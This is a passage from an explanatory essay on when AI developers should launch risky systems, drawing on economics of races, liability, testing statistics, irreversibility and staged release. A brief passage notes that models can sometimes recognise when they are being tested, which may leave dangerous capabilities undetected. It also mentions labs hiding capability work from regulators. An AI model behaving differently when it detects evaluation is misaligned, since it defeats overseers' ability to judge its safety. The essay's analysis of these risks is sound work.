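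From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time in the 10 percent group, 55.8 percent in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90 percent group would be more careful than the 60 percent group, but it wasn't. They had also predicted that a person's general taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would matter, but found no sign that it did. The 10 percent group, which they added later, played Unsafe more often, but 69 percent of its members were South African, against 23 percent in the 60 percent group, and the difference in play was not significant once the analysis allowed for this and other characteristics.

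The clearest pattern was imitation. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind makes people take risks. That effect appears when both players have just played Safe, and even then it is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

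Everyone in the experiment played against a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from the race. A few pounds are also a poor stand-in for the survival of a company. But the experiment does suggest that people don't always avoid a high risk they bear themselves when a prize is at stake.

### Would charging developers for the harm be enough?

A charge on only the player who causes the disaster would bring D back into the suicide-region calculation, because a player could avoid the charge by waiting. With the numbers above, a $500 billion charge would raise the prize needed to trigger a launch from $125 billion to $250 billion. For the players to wait as long as is best for them jointly, the charge would have to be twice the loss each would suffer, or $10 trillion, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges nobody could put up in advance. Sharing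 the prize has the same effect without a charge, but the loser would have to receive about 48 percent.

Gan's results support the same conclusion. Making each lab count its rivals' losses cuts the risk from 75 to 33 percent, which is still more than five times the risk under the common rule. In the milder case, where racing carries a 25 percent risk, Gan's figures imply that the same change would cut it to about 8 percent, compared with 3.8 percent under the common rule. The change therefore achieves most of the common rule's reduction in risk when the danger is moderate, and a smaller share when it is extreme.

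In principle, a larger charge could make up the difference. A racing lab in Gan's model slows down only if a month of delay lowers the hazard 33 times as much as the common rule requires. To bring the lab to the common rule's pace, a charge would have to make it treat a disaster as about 33 times as costly as the loss of its own business. For a developer worth $1 trillion, that is $33 trillion. The figure is rough, but the problem doesn't depend on its exact size. A catastrophe that destroys a developer takes everything it owns, so the threat of a larger bill would not slow it down. Charges can work for disasters that leave the developer solvent. For larger ones, the developer has to hand over the money before the launch, or the reward for arriving first has to shrink.

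A charge must also apply to every competitor. If it applied to only one lab, the effect would be like that lab slowing down alone, and its rivals would keep most of their speed.

A common rule avoids the problem of payment because it limits speed directly, so nobody has to estimate the harm. But it gives each lab a strong reason to cheat. At the rule's pace, a lab that secretly accelerated for a month would lose less than 0.1 percent from added hazard and gain 2.75 percent from interest and better odds. To enforce the rule, a regulator would have to see how much computing power each lab really devotes to capability research, and Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden capabilities suggests that the rule would weaken as labs became better at hiding that work.

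## What if the defect cannot be detected before launch?

The launch rule and the race models both assume that the chance of disaster is known. In practice, a developer may know about a danger that its customers cannot see, or it may be as unaware as they are. The difference matters because laws and markets can get a company to disclose only dangers it already knows about.

### When only the seller knows

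In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed that good products can disappear from the market when buyers can't judge quality, even if no seller lies. Suppose a safe machine costs $100 to make and is worth $130 to a buyer, while a dangerous one that looks the same costs $60 and is worth $70. If half the machines on sale are safe, buyers will pay up to the average value, $100, and the makers of safe machines just cover their costs. If only 40 percent are safe, buyers will pay no more than $94. The makers of safe machines then lose money and stop selling, buyers come to expect a dangerous machine, and the price falls to $70. A safe machine sold for $115 would benefit both buyer and maker, but buyers can't tell which machines are safe.

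Repeat customers, as in Klein and Leffler, are one solution. Another is for the company to reveal its product's safety through the price. In *Product Safety* (a 1992 working paper, published in a journal in 1995), Daughety and Reinganum work out when this is possible. In their model, a single company sells a product that injures some of its users, and a riskier version is cheaper to make. The law divides the loss from each injury between the company and the user. The company knows the chance of injury, but buyers see only the price.

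Suppose that lowering the chance of injury by one percentage point adds $2 to the cost of making each unit. If the company must pay $100 per injury, the safer version saves only $1 a unit in claims, so it costs a net $1 more to sell. A high price then signals safety, because it drives some customers away, and a company with a dangerous product would lose more from that since it earns more on each sale. If the company must pay $500 per injury, the safer version saves $5 a unit in claims, so it costs a net $3 less to sell. A low price then signals safety, because it attracts more customers and so leads to more claims, which would be too expensive for a company with a dangerous product. At $200 per injury, the savings in claims equal the added production cost, and customers can't infer safety from the price.

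Every company except the one with the most dangerous product has to signal its risk by charging more or less than it would if buyers could see that risk, and so earns less. This reduces the reward for finding a safe design. Daughety and Reinganum model development as a series of draws, each of which costs money and yields a design with a random level of risk. When injuries cost the company more than safer production would, it keeps drawing until it finds a design that is safe enough, but it settles for a riskier one if buyers can't see the difference. Such a company would welcome a legal minimum standard, because with the most dangerous products banned, it would not have to cut its price so far to show that its own is safer.

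A company may even reject a design for being too safe when injuries cost it less than safer production would. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of a costly drug made from a rare plant, with only mild side effects. A company might replace it with a cheaper and somewhat less safe synthetic version.

A law could require companies to disclose what they know. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, a later paper by the same economists, finds that whether this works better than relying on liability depends on whether the company faces substantial liability for the harm. It also finds that even a few customers who always assume a product is safe weaken a company's incentive to disclose voluntarily.

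### When the victims are not the buyers

Price can signal safety only because buyers pay less for a product that might injure them. If the product endangers only the neighbours, buyers pay the same for a safe version as for a dangerous one, as they did for the appliances whose maker polluted the river. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, the company would then have no reason to distort its price to convince buyers that its product is safe. Its price would still vary with the risk, because its costs do. A neighbour who knew those costs could work out how dangerous the product was, but could not respond by refusing to buy it, because the neighbour is not a customer.

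The amount the company pays per injury still matters. If it pays $100 for each injured neighbour, every extra percentage point of risk earns it $1 a unit, so it prefers the dangerous version, and full public knowledge of the danger would not change that by itself. If it pays $500, it prefers the safe version, even if nobody else knows which one it sells. Liability to outsiders therefore works as an incentive but not as a signal. Disclosure can still help outsiders indirectly, by giving a court or regulator information to act on.

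Daughety and Reinganum also assume that claims cannot bankrupt the company, because it sells other products. Suppose that each injury costs $500 but the company can pay only $25. The dangerous version is then once again cheaper to sell, and a low price suggests danger instead of safety. A catastrophe by definition causes more harm than the company could pay for, so a developer's willingness to sell cheaply and widely is no evidence that its product is safe.

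### How many clean tests are enough?

So far the company has known how dangerous its product is. If it doesn't, it can test. Suppose the product fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent trials all go well is

(1 − p)^n ≈ exp(−p · n)

When p · n is 3, this chance is about 5 percent. So after n trials without a failure, a developer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate above

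p = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

According to the rule of three in statistics, if a product passes n trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A product with a higher failure rate would have had at least a 95 percent chance of failing during those trials. After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If one of the trials fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million in total.

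The rule shows how little testing can reveal about a rare disaster. Suppose a product has a 20 percent chance of containing a defect that causes a disaster once in a million uses, and is safe without it. After 100,000 clean trials, the chance that the defect is there is still 18.4 percent. After three million, it is 1.2 percent. But if the defect would cause a disaster only once in a billion uses, three million clean trials leave the chance at 19.95 percent. If the defect exists and customers then use the product five billion times, a disaster is almost certain.

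Engineers met this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this rate leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

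In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test software for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about once in 1.14 million years for a single copy. Ten thousand copies running side by side would take about 114 years to produce one failure. A proper test would take longer still, because one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

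Fixing bugs as testing finds them doesn't save enough time. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment with six programs and assumed that each program would keep improving at the rate observed so far. To reach the target, testers would have had to remove 9 to 58 bugs, depending on the program, and finding the last one alone would have taken 45,000 to 680,000 years. Real programs also contain bugs that very rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

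Developers can also have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, the chance that two fail together in an hour, at one run per second, is about one in 100 million. But if their failures coincide, the chance could be as high as one in 100. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same doubt about independence applies when a developer uses one AI model to check another.

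### What a clean record is worth

A manager usually wants to know how long the system will keep working, which the rule of three doesn't estimate. Littlewood and Strigini assume a particular form of complete ignorance about the failure rate and find that, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of at least t more failure-free hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of another 9,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion such hours already observed, or other strong reasons for confidence.

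A developer's record of safe launches is a reason to expect the next one to be safe, but a weak one. If nothing else is known about a method that has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer that had launched ten models without a catastrophe would therefore put the chance of another safe launch at 11 in 12, leaving a risk of about 8 percent. The formula overstates the risk if there are other grounds for thinking catastrophes are rare, and understates it if the next model differs from the earlier ones, as more capable models generally do.

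Complex systems can still be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini note that American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers could confirm this reliability only after many switches had been in service.

Cheaper computing has since made more testing possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted. AI developers can similarly run huge numbers of automated trials, but the rule of three applies only to trials that resemble real use and that somebody can score correctly. Askell and colleagues point out that AI systems accept too many different inputs for developers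 to avoid this problem by checking them all.

Attackers are the clearest example of unrepresentative trials. Someone looking for a prompt that ordinary users would type once in a billion times might find it in the first week. Recent AI models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this could leave dangerous capabilities undetected before release.

### Launch or not

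The launch rule assumes that the company will eventually launch and only has to decide when. This makes sense as long as testing lowers the risk. With the earlier figures (a 20 percent risk of a $100 billion loss and $100 million for each month of delay), a company that bears the whole loss should test only if a month of testing removes at least 0.5 percent of the risk. For a company that bears 5 percent of the loss, the threshold is about 10 percent. If testing removes less than that, it costs the company more than it saves, and the company should either launch now or not at all.

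Launching is then worthwhile for society if

value of the launch > risk · total loss

and worthwhile for the company if

value of the launch to the company > risk · internal share · total loss

The launch is worthwhile for society only if its value exceeds the expected loss of $20 billion, which is 20 percent of $100 billion. A company that bears 5 percent of the loss launches if it expects to earn more than $1 billion. If a product is worth $10 billion and the company captures all of that value, the company launches it, and society's expected net loss is $10 billion.

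Buyers usually gain something too, which narrows the gap. If they gained four times as much as the company, a launch that earned the company $4 billion would be worth $20 billion in total, just enough to justify it. The company would still go ahead with launches that earned it between $1 billion and $4 billion, even though it shouldn't.

A company with a small internal share may also launch no matter how likely the disaster is. In this example, its share of the loss is $5 billion, so if it cares only about profit and the launch is worth more than that, it will launch even if disaster is certain. But with the launch rule, even a company that bears 5 percent of the loss tests for a few months.

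Waiting can still be right if somebody is developing a better test. Suppose a test that reliably reveals the defect is a year away, the year's delay costs $1.2 billion, and the launch is worth $10 billion. For society, launching now has an expected value of −$10 billion, and waiting has an expected value of $6.8 billion, because the product has an 80 percent chance of being safe. A company that bears 5 percent of the harm expects $9 billion from launching now. If it waits, it expects at most $7.8 billion, even counting the profit from launching after the test has found the defect.

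### The most optimistic developer goes first

These calculations depend on the 20 percent estimate, which tests can't confirm. Developers will therefore disagree about it, and the one with the lowest estimate has the most reason to launch.

Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. When several companies bid for something whose value none of them knows exactly, such as the right to drill for oil, the one that overestimates it most tends to win and pay too much. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a version in which everybody wants only what is best for the world. If any member of a group can act alone, the group acts whenever its most optimistic member thinks it should. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who reportedly thought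 that a few could do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. With five people and errors of typical size 1, there is more than a 50% chance that somebody will take an action whose true value is −1.

The table applies this to AI. The true risk is again a 20 percent chance of a $100 billion loss, and the launch is worth $10 billion, so launching is justified only if the risk is below 10 percent. Each developer cares about everybody's losses and estimates the risk with an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The last column shows what would happen if the developers averaged their estimates and decided together.

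| Developers | Lowest estimate, on average | Chance that at least one launches | Chance of launch if they average their estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 percent | 16 percent | 16 percent |
| 2 | 14 percent | 29 percent | 8 percent |
| 5 | 8 percent | 58 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 | 5 percent | 82 percent | Less than 0.1 percent |

This problem can arise without selfishness, but selfishness makes it worse. A profit-seeking developer that bears 5 percent of the loss would accept the same risk of up to 10 percent for a launch worth only $500 million to it, even though society should accept no more than 0.5 percent for that launch.

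Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should discuss their evidence or, if that is impossible, be more cautious than their own estimates imply. Similarly, sensible bidders in an auction bid less than their estimates, because they win mainly when they have guessed too high. In one of the paper's examples, where the true values of actions vary as much as people's errors, the threshold for acting rises from an estimated value of zero to 0.54 for each person in a group of two, and to 1 for each person in a group of four. Each person therefore has to know roughly how many others could act.

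The model assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it. But AI developers launch different systems, so the most optimistic developer may be the one whose system is the safest. The model also assumes that developers' errors are independent, and they may not be. If all the developers rely on the same flawed test, they will share its error, and averaging their estimates won't remove it.

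A more general objection is that when an action is beneficial but most people are too timid to try it, a larger group makes it more likely that somebody will. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that this is the more common case, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The objection is stronger for ordinary inventions than for catastrophes, because many successful inventions can't make up for one disaster that ends everything. Bostrom and colleagues also recognise the opposite error, in which any member of a group can block an action and so the most pessimistic one decides, as when a permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. A safety board on which every member had a veto would reject some launches it ought to allow.

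### What can developers do when tests are not enough?

Littlewood and Strigini list three options for a critical system whose safety nobody can demonstrate in advance. Its owners can use it with limited confidence, not use it, or accept a weaker safety requirement, at least at first. They argue that accepting a weaker requirement is a political decision about acceptable risk, and that engineers shouldn't disguise it by claiming more than their evidence supports. AI developers and their critics have proposed several ways to make the decision less risky.

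One option is staged access, which starts with a small trial release like the one in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. Giving a system to a twentieth of the customers may cut the possible harm to a twentieth, but it cuts the benefit in the same proportion, so a launch that was unjustified at full size remains unjustified. Staged access helps only if the first users reveal the defect while the developer can still withdraw the system, and they reveal more the more they use it. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a stage that adds 10 percent to the trouble-free use so far has a 9 percent chance of producing the first failure, while a stage that multiplies that use by ten has a 90 percent chance. A developer that wants early warning should therefore expand in small steps. Staged access helps little if the harm doesn't depend on the number of users, for example because one malicious user could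 cause all of it.

Outside evaluation deals better with hidden knowledge. An evaluator with access to a developer's results can report a danger the developer would have kept quiet about, and gains no sales from an optimistic estimate. An evaluator that examines several developers can also compare their estimates, which brings the decision closer to the last column of the table. But the rule of three applies to outside evaluators too. If the defect appears once in a billion uses, three million clean trials by the evaluator are no more informative than three million by the developer.

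A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine test results with other reasons for confidence, such as a simple design, small changes from a trusted earlier version, or limits on what the system can reach. Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993 that combining evidence in this way supports stronger claims than any one source, though not dramatically stronger ones. Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

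The weak point of a safety case is the argument itself. Suppose a safety case shows that the risk of a disaster is one in a million if its assumptions hold, but there is a 10 percent chance that they don't, in which case the risk is still 20 percent. The overall risk is then about 2 percent. That lowers the expected loss from $20 billion to $2 billion, but the overall risk is still 20,000 times the figure in the safety case. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that if they rewrote their original paper, they would emphasize this kind of doubt more. They complain that engineers rarely collect evidence on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, and that a widely used safety standard recommends good practices without any agreement on how reliable the resulting systems are. Some engineers they respect would rather not use probabilities, because they think such numbers encourage self-deception.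 Littlewood and Strigini reply that a low probability of safety is useful information, even if it is unwelcome.

Better information changes a launch decision only if some possible finding would stop the launch. No finding would stop a profit-seeking company that stands to gain $10 billion from launching and lose $5 billion in a disaster. The company might still fix a fault that an evaluator discovered, if the repair were cheap, but it would launch however high the estimated risk. In such cases, outside evaluation and safety cases protect outsiders only if someone who bears more of the loss than the company, or who answers to the people who do, can block the launch.

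## What if the defect cannot be repaired after launch?

A company that can repair its product after launch, as General Electric could with its refrigerators, needs to know less about it beforehand. Software companies rely on repair more than most, and economists who study them have found that releasing a faulty product early can benefit both customers and the company. Their argument does not hold when nobody can undo the harm.

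### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software company that can fix bugs after release by sending customers an update, or patch. A patch costs the same to write whether ten people or ten million install it. If it costs $100,000 and saves each customer $1, it isn't worth writing for 10,000 customers, but for a million it saves ten times what it costs. General Electric had to repair each refrigerator separately, so twice as many refrigerators would have cost roughly twice as much to repair.

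A software company therefore has a reason to release early, with more bugs, and patch them later, when it can spread the cost over more customers. If costs are comparable, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist selling physical goods, but spends more on support afterwards.

Arora and colleagues find that a software monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs, and patches it less, than would be best for society. This is probably because a monopolist keeps its price high and sells fewer copies than would benefit society most, so patches are worth less to it and it does more of its repairs before release.

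An earlier version of the paper, by Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), adds a competitor. The company whose product customers value more always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and the company spends more on patching it. Competition thus brings forward a launch that would have come too late, although it might bring it too far forward. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of companies and found that competition also affects how long companies take to repair known faults.

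Most people use AI models over the internet, as software hosted on the provider's computers. Li and Kumar (2022), in *Managing Software-as-a-Service*, point out that providers can update hosted software easily, but that a single problem can affect every user. When hosted software fails, the provider bears more of the cost than a company whose customers run the software themselves, so under the launch rule it should launch later.

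*Patching the Cloud* (2015) reaches the opposite result. The hosted provider does best by releasing earlier than the traditional company, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them. It also makes a larger profit. After patching, its product still has more defects than the traditional one, but possibly fewer than would be best for society.

The two results are compatible because the rest of the cost falls on outsiders in the launch rule and on customers in the software case. Customers will pay less for a program that causes them trouble, so the provider loses money over their problems even if it never compensates them. Moving the cost from customers to the provider therefore need not make the provider more careful. The provider may also be able to deal with a failure more cheaply than thousands of customers could, which would be another reason to release early.

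### What repair is worth

In the launch rule's main example, the product starts with a 20 percent risk of a $100 billion loss, and each month of testing costs $100 million. A company that bears the whole loss tests for 13.6 months. If the company could repair the defect quickly enough to avoid 90 percent of the loss, the harm would cost $10 billion, and it would do best to launch after 6.0 months of testing, 7.7 months sooner. The risk remaining at launch would be ten times as high, at 3.3 percent, but the expected total cost would be $0.9 billion, compared with $1.4 billion if the company still tested for 13.6 months.

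If repair turns out to be impossible, the same early launch is a mistake, because its expected cost is $3.9 billion, compared with $1.7 billion for a launch after 13.6 months.

A company may not know in advance whether it can repair the defect. If it is 90 percent sure the repair will work, the expected loss from the defect is $19 billion instead of $10 billion, and the company should test for 8.1 months. More than half of the $19 billion comes from the 10 percent chance that the repair fails.

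Repair also limits the damage a careless company can do. A company that bears 5 percent of a repairable loss has so little at stake that it launches without testing, and the expected total cost is $2 billion. When repair is impossible, the same company tests for 3.7 months, but the expected total cost is $7 billion. Outsiders are therefore safer with an untested product that will be repaired than with a partly tested one that can't be.

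But the company also needs an incentive to repair the defect. Suppose the repair costs $1 billion and prevents $90 billion of harm. A company that bears 5 percent of the harm saves $4.5 billion and makes the repair. A company that bears 1 percent saves only $900 million, so it leaves the defect alone. The internal share therefore affects whether a company repairs a defect, as well as when it launches.

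### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, consider whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore. Suppose a dam would be worth $10 million, and the untouched valley is worth either $2 million or $16 million, with equal probability. The valley is worth $9 million on average, so a government that had to decide today would build the dam.

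Now suppose that a study will reveal the valley's value in a few years, and that the delay costs $1 million. By waiting, the government can keep the valley if it is worth $16 million and build the dam if the valley is worth only $2 million. Waiting is worth $13 million on average, or $12 million after the cost of delay, which is more than the $10 million from building now. Waiting is better even if the government is indifferent to risk, because it can then act on what the study finds, which it could not do once the valley was under water.

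Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment quasi-option value. The OECD lists three requirements for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. If the government could drain and restore the valley, it could build now and change its mind later. If no study were coming, waiting would only cost money. Arrow and Fisher conclude that an efficient policy will generally restrict an irreversible activity to some extent. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how quasi-option value relates to a similar value that Dixit and Pindyck found in business investment. Companies also gain by waiting before they commit money they can't get back, but they have no such reason to wait when the irreversible loss would fall on outsiders.

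Acemoglu and Lensman use similar reasoning in their model of technology adoption. In simplified form, their rule is that a sector should switch to the new technology when

yearly gain in output > yearly chance of disaster · chance of being unable to switch back · loss from being stuck

In their example, the chance of disaster is again 20 percent and half of the sectors cannot switch back. If a disaster is coming, it has about a 5 percent chance of happening each year, so the overall chance in the first year is about 1 percent. In the safest sectors, the damage after a disaster would equal the sector's entire output, so a stuck sector would lose all its future output, which is worth about 50 years of its present output. The new technology would have to raise output by 25 percent (0.01 · 0.5 · 50) to justify switching immediately.

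At first, however, the new technology is no better than the old one, and in the slower version of the example its output grows only 0.6 percentage points a year faster. So under the rule, even the safest sectors should wait about 18 years before adopting it. By then, if nothing has gone wrong, the chance that a disaster is coming has fallen from 20 to about 9 percent.

If every sector could switch back, the right-hand side of the rule would be zero, and society should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one, no matter how likely a disaster was. This follows from the model's assumption that harm begins with the disaster and stops when a sector stops using the technology. That assumption may suit disinformation or an unreliable program, but an AI catastrophe might do most of its harm before anybody could react.

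Acemoglu and Lensman also give a reason to adopt a very promising technology slowly. If its output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, its total benefits are enormous and a few years' delay hardly reduces them, while a disaster could do permanent damage on the same scale. The best rate of adoption then falls towards zero. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt it sooner.

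### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger over time, whether or not anybody uses the technology. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. If people can learn about the harm only by using the technology, they learn nothing about it by waiting.

Software companies learn a lot about errors from their users. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, explain that testers often can't reproduce an error that a customer has found, because the cause lies in the customer's computer and the other programs on it. Automatic error reports include information about that computer. Microsoft said in 2002 that such reports had helped it eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million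 crash reports a day by 2010.

In August and Niculescu's model, the company finds bugs after release at a rate that depends on how many users send reports. If a million people use a program, a tenth of them send reports, and each person who reports is a thousandth as useful as a professional tester, the users do the work of 100 testers. But the company has to pay to process the reports, and if this is expensive and its development methods are poor, a higher reporting rate may make it better to release later.

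Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a society that learns whether a technology is harmful by using it. (Gans is not the Gan who modeled three racing labs.) The model has two periods. The more people use the technology in the first period, the better the chance of finding out whether it is harmful. If 40 percent of people use a harmful technology, there is a 40 percent chance that society will notice the harm in time for the second period.

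The table applies his model to a technology that would bring $10 billion in benefits per period if everybody used it, but would also do $100 billion of harm per period if it turned out to be harmful. Benefits and harm in the second period count 90 percent as much as those in the first. The entries show how many people should use the technology in the first period.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Nobody can learn from use | People can learn from use and stop | People can learn from use but not stop |
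|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | Everybody | Everybody | 65 percent |
| 11 percent | Nobody | Everybody | 44 percent |
| 15 percent | Nobody | Everybody | Nobody |

When the chance of harm is 15 percent, society expects to lose $5 billion in the first period. If people can stop using the technology, the launch is still worthwhile, because it shows whether the technology is safe, and society can benefit from a safe one in the second period. This holds up to a chance of harm of about 17 percent.

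If people can't stop using a technology, the chance to learn from its use can be a reason to hold some people back or to let some people try it. With nothing to learn, everybody would use the technology immediately at a risk of 8 percent, and nobody would use it at 11 percent. When people can learn from use, it is better in both cases for only some to start, while the rest wait in case the first users discover harm. Gradual release therefore makes sense for an irreversible technology only if the risk is moderate.

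Gans notes that testing before release works well for drugs and buildings, but less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. For example, a trial of a new social media algorithm may be too short or too small to reveal harmful changes in behaviour that appear once the algorithm is widely used.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a different kind of gradual release, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors where the technology could do little damage may use it freely, while more dangerous sectors have to wait until a set date. They prove that when firms ignore part of the damage, at least one policy of this kind is always better than leaving them alone. A regulator needs to know roughly which uses are dangerous, but not exactly how dangerous they are.

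### Why small failures may not be enough

A company receives a crash report when its program fails on a customer's computer. But when an AI model helps a customer break into someone else's computer, the customer has no reason to report it. A company that learns about defects from use is therefore likely to discover harm to customers sooner than harm to outsiders.

The company also has to act on what it learns. A developer that earned $10 billion per period but bore only $5 billion of the harm would keep going, just as it would have launched regardless of the test results. Acemoglu and Lensman rule this out by assuming that firms bear enough of the damage to stop if they can. They note in a footnote that, without this assumption, firms would keep using the technology in some sectors even after a disaster.

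Customers may be unable to stop using a defective product even when the company is willing to withdraw it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools use language models, it may be impossible to remove them, even if they clearly harm students' learning. Gans adds that switching requires a safer alternative. Market pressure could lead the whole industry to develop a single kind of AI, and by the time its dangers were discovered, the alternatives would be too far behind. He cites research on nuclear power, where military needs led countries to choose reactor designs that were not the safest or most efficient. He therefore recommends public funding for kinds of AI that companies are neglecting.

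### What a developer can still withdraw

Hosted AI models are the most like ordinary software, because the developer can change a model for every customer at once or switch it off. This prevents further harm but doesn't undo what the model has already done. Switching off Anthropic's model would not have removed its malicious software package from the 15 systems that ran it. A developer can also lose control of a hosted model if somebody steals a copy.

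Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anybody who downloads the weights can run, copy or modify the model. If the developer later discovers a defect, it can release a corrected version, but it can't make anybody switch, and people who want to exploit the defect will keep the old one. The same problem arises if somebody discovers a dangerous use years after publication.

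Repairs often fail to reach people who would want them. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Google examined more than 750,000 container images, the packages that companies use to run programs in the cloud, over six years. They found that important security fixes to the original software often reached the programs built on it weeks late or not at all, leaving known weaknesses in place.

The launch rule therefore gives different dates for hosting a model and publishing its weights. If the developer can avoid 90 percent of the harm by withdrawing a hosted model, it should offer the model to customers after 6.0 months of testing. If it can't repair published copies at all, it should publish the weights only after 13.6 months. It should wait even longer if hosting already brings in most of the revenue, since delaying publication then costs less than $100 million a month. In the meantime,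 the developer can learn from how customers use the hosted version.

Publishing the weights early also lets independent researchers look for faults that the developer missed, and it means users don't have to rely on one company. These arguments are most persuasive for weak models, whose worst possible harm is small. They are less persuasive for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because even if researchers find a fault, nobody can remove it from every copy.

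A catastrophe that killed everybody would leave no one to learn from it. In Gans's model, society accepts an expected loss in the first period because it can stop in the second if the technology proves harmful. If the harm ends everything in the first period, the option to stop has no value. People can learn only in ways that don't risk the catastrophe, such as tests, theory and experience with weaker systems. The case for waiting is strongest here, as long as these methods are teaching people something. Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers don't apply directly, because the two economists measure damage as lost output and acknowledge that this may not suit existential risk.

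Failures in weaker systems can warn developers of a problem while the damage is still small. For example, a more capable system might repeat the attack on Hugging Face with much worse results, and developers have a chance to fix the problem first. But this works only for dangers that weaker systems already pose. If a danger appears only above some level of ability, the first failure may be a catastrophe.

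## Can the law make developers carry the cost to outsiders?

Outsiders harmed by a company usually need a court, because they can't take their business elsewhere as customers can. Liability gives victims a legal claim to compensation, which turns an external cost into an internal one. The appliance maker in the earlier example saved $40 an appliance by dumping its waste into a river. If the waste does $60 of damage per appliance and courts make the company pay for it, dumping costs $20 more than it saves, so the company stops even if its customers don't care about the river. The economist Steven Shavell argues in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that liability matters most when the victims are strangers to the company. Customers who notice a risk already pay less for the product, which gives the company another reason to reduce it.

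In the launch rule, liability raises the internal share, so the company tests for longer before it launches.

### Negligence and strict liability

A company that causes harm usually has to pay only if it was negligent, meaning that it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Under strict liability, which courts apply mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives, the company pays no matter how careful it was.

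If courts made no mistakes and the company could always pay, strict liability and negligence would both produce the right launch date. Under strict liability, the company would compare the cost of testing with the whole expected loss. In the launch rule's main example, where the loss is $100 billion, it would stop testing after 13.6 months. Under negligence, the court would set 13.6 months as the standard. A company that met it would spend about $1.4 billion on testing and owe nothing after an accident, while one that stopped earlier would be liable for the whole loss. The company would therefore test for 13.6 months under this rule too.

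Negligence is much harder for a court to apply than strict liability. Under strict liability, the court only has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence, it also has to decide how much testing was enough, which depends on the initial risk, how quickly testing reduces it and what delay costs. Even developers don't know these things with confidence.

Negligence is also weaker than strict liability at stopping launches that shouldn't happen at all. After 13.6 months of testing, the product still has an expected harm of $333 million, which a careful company doesn't have to pay. If the product is worth $1.5 billion, the company will launch it because testing costs $1.4 billion, even though the total cost to society is $1.7 billion. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the harm too, so it would abandon the product. This matters for AI because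 American courts don't treat not building a system as a precaution that a reasonable developer should have taken, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil notes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

### When the company cannot pay

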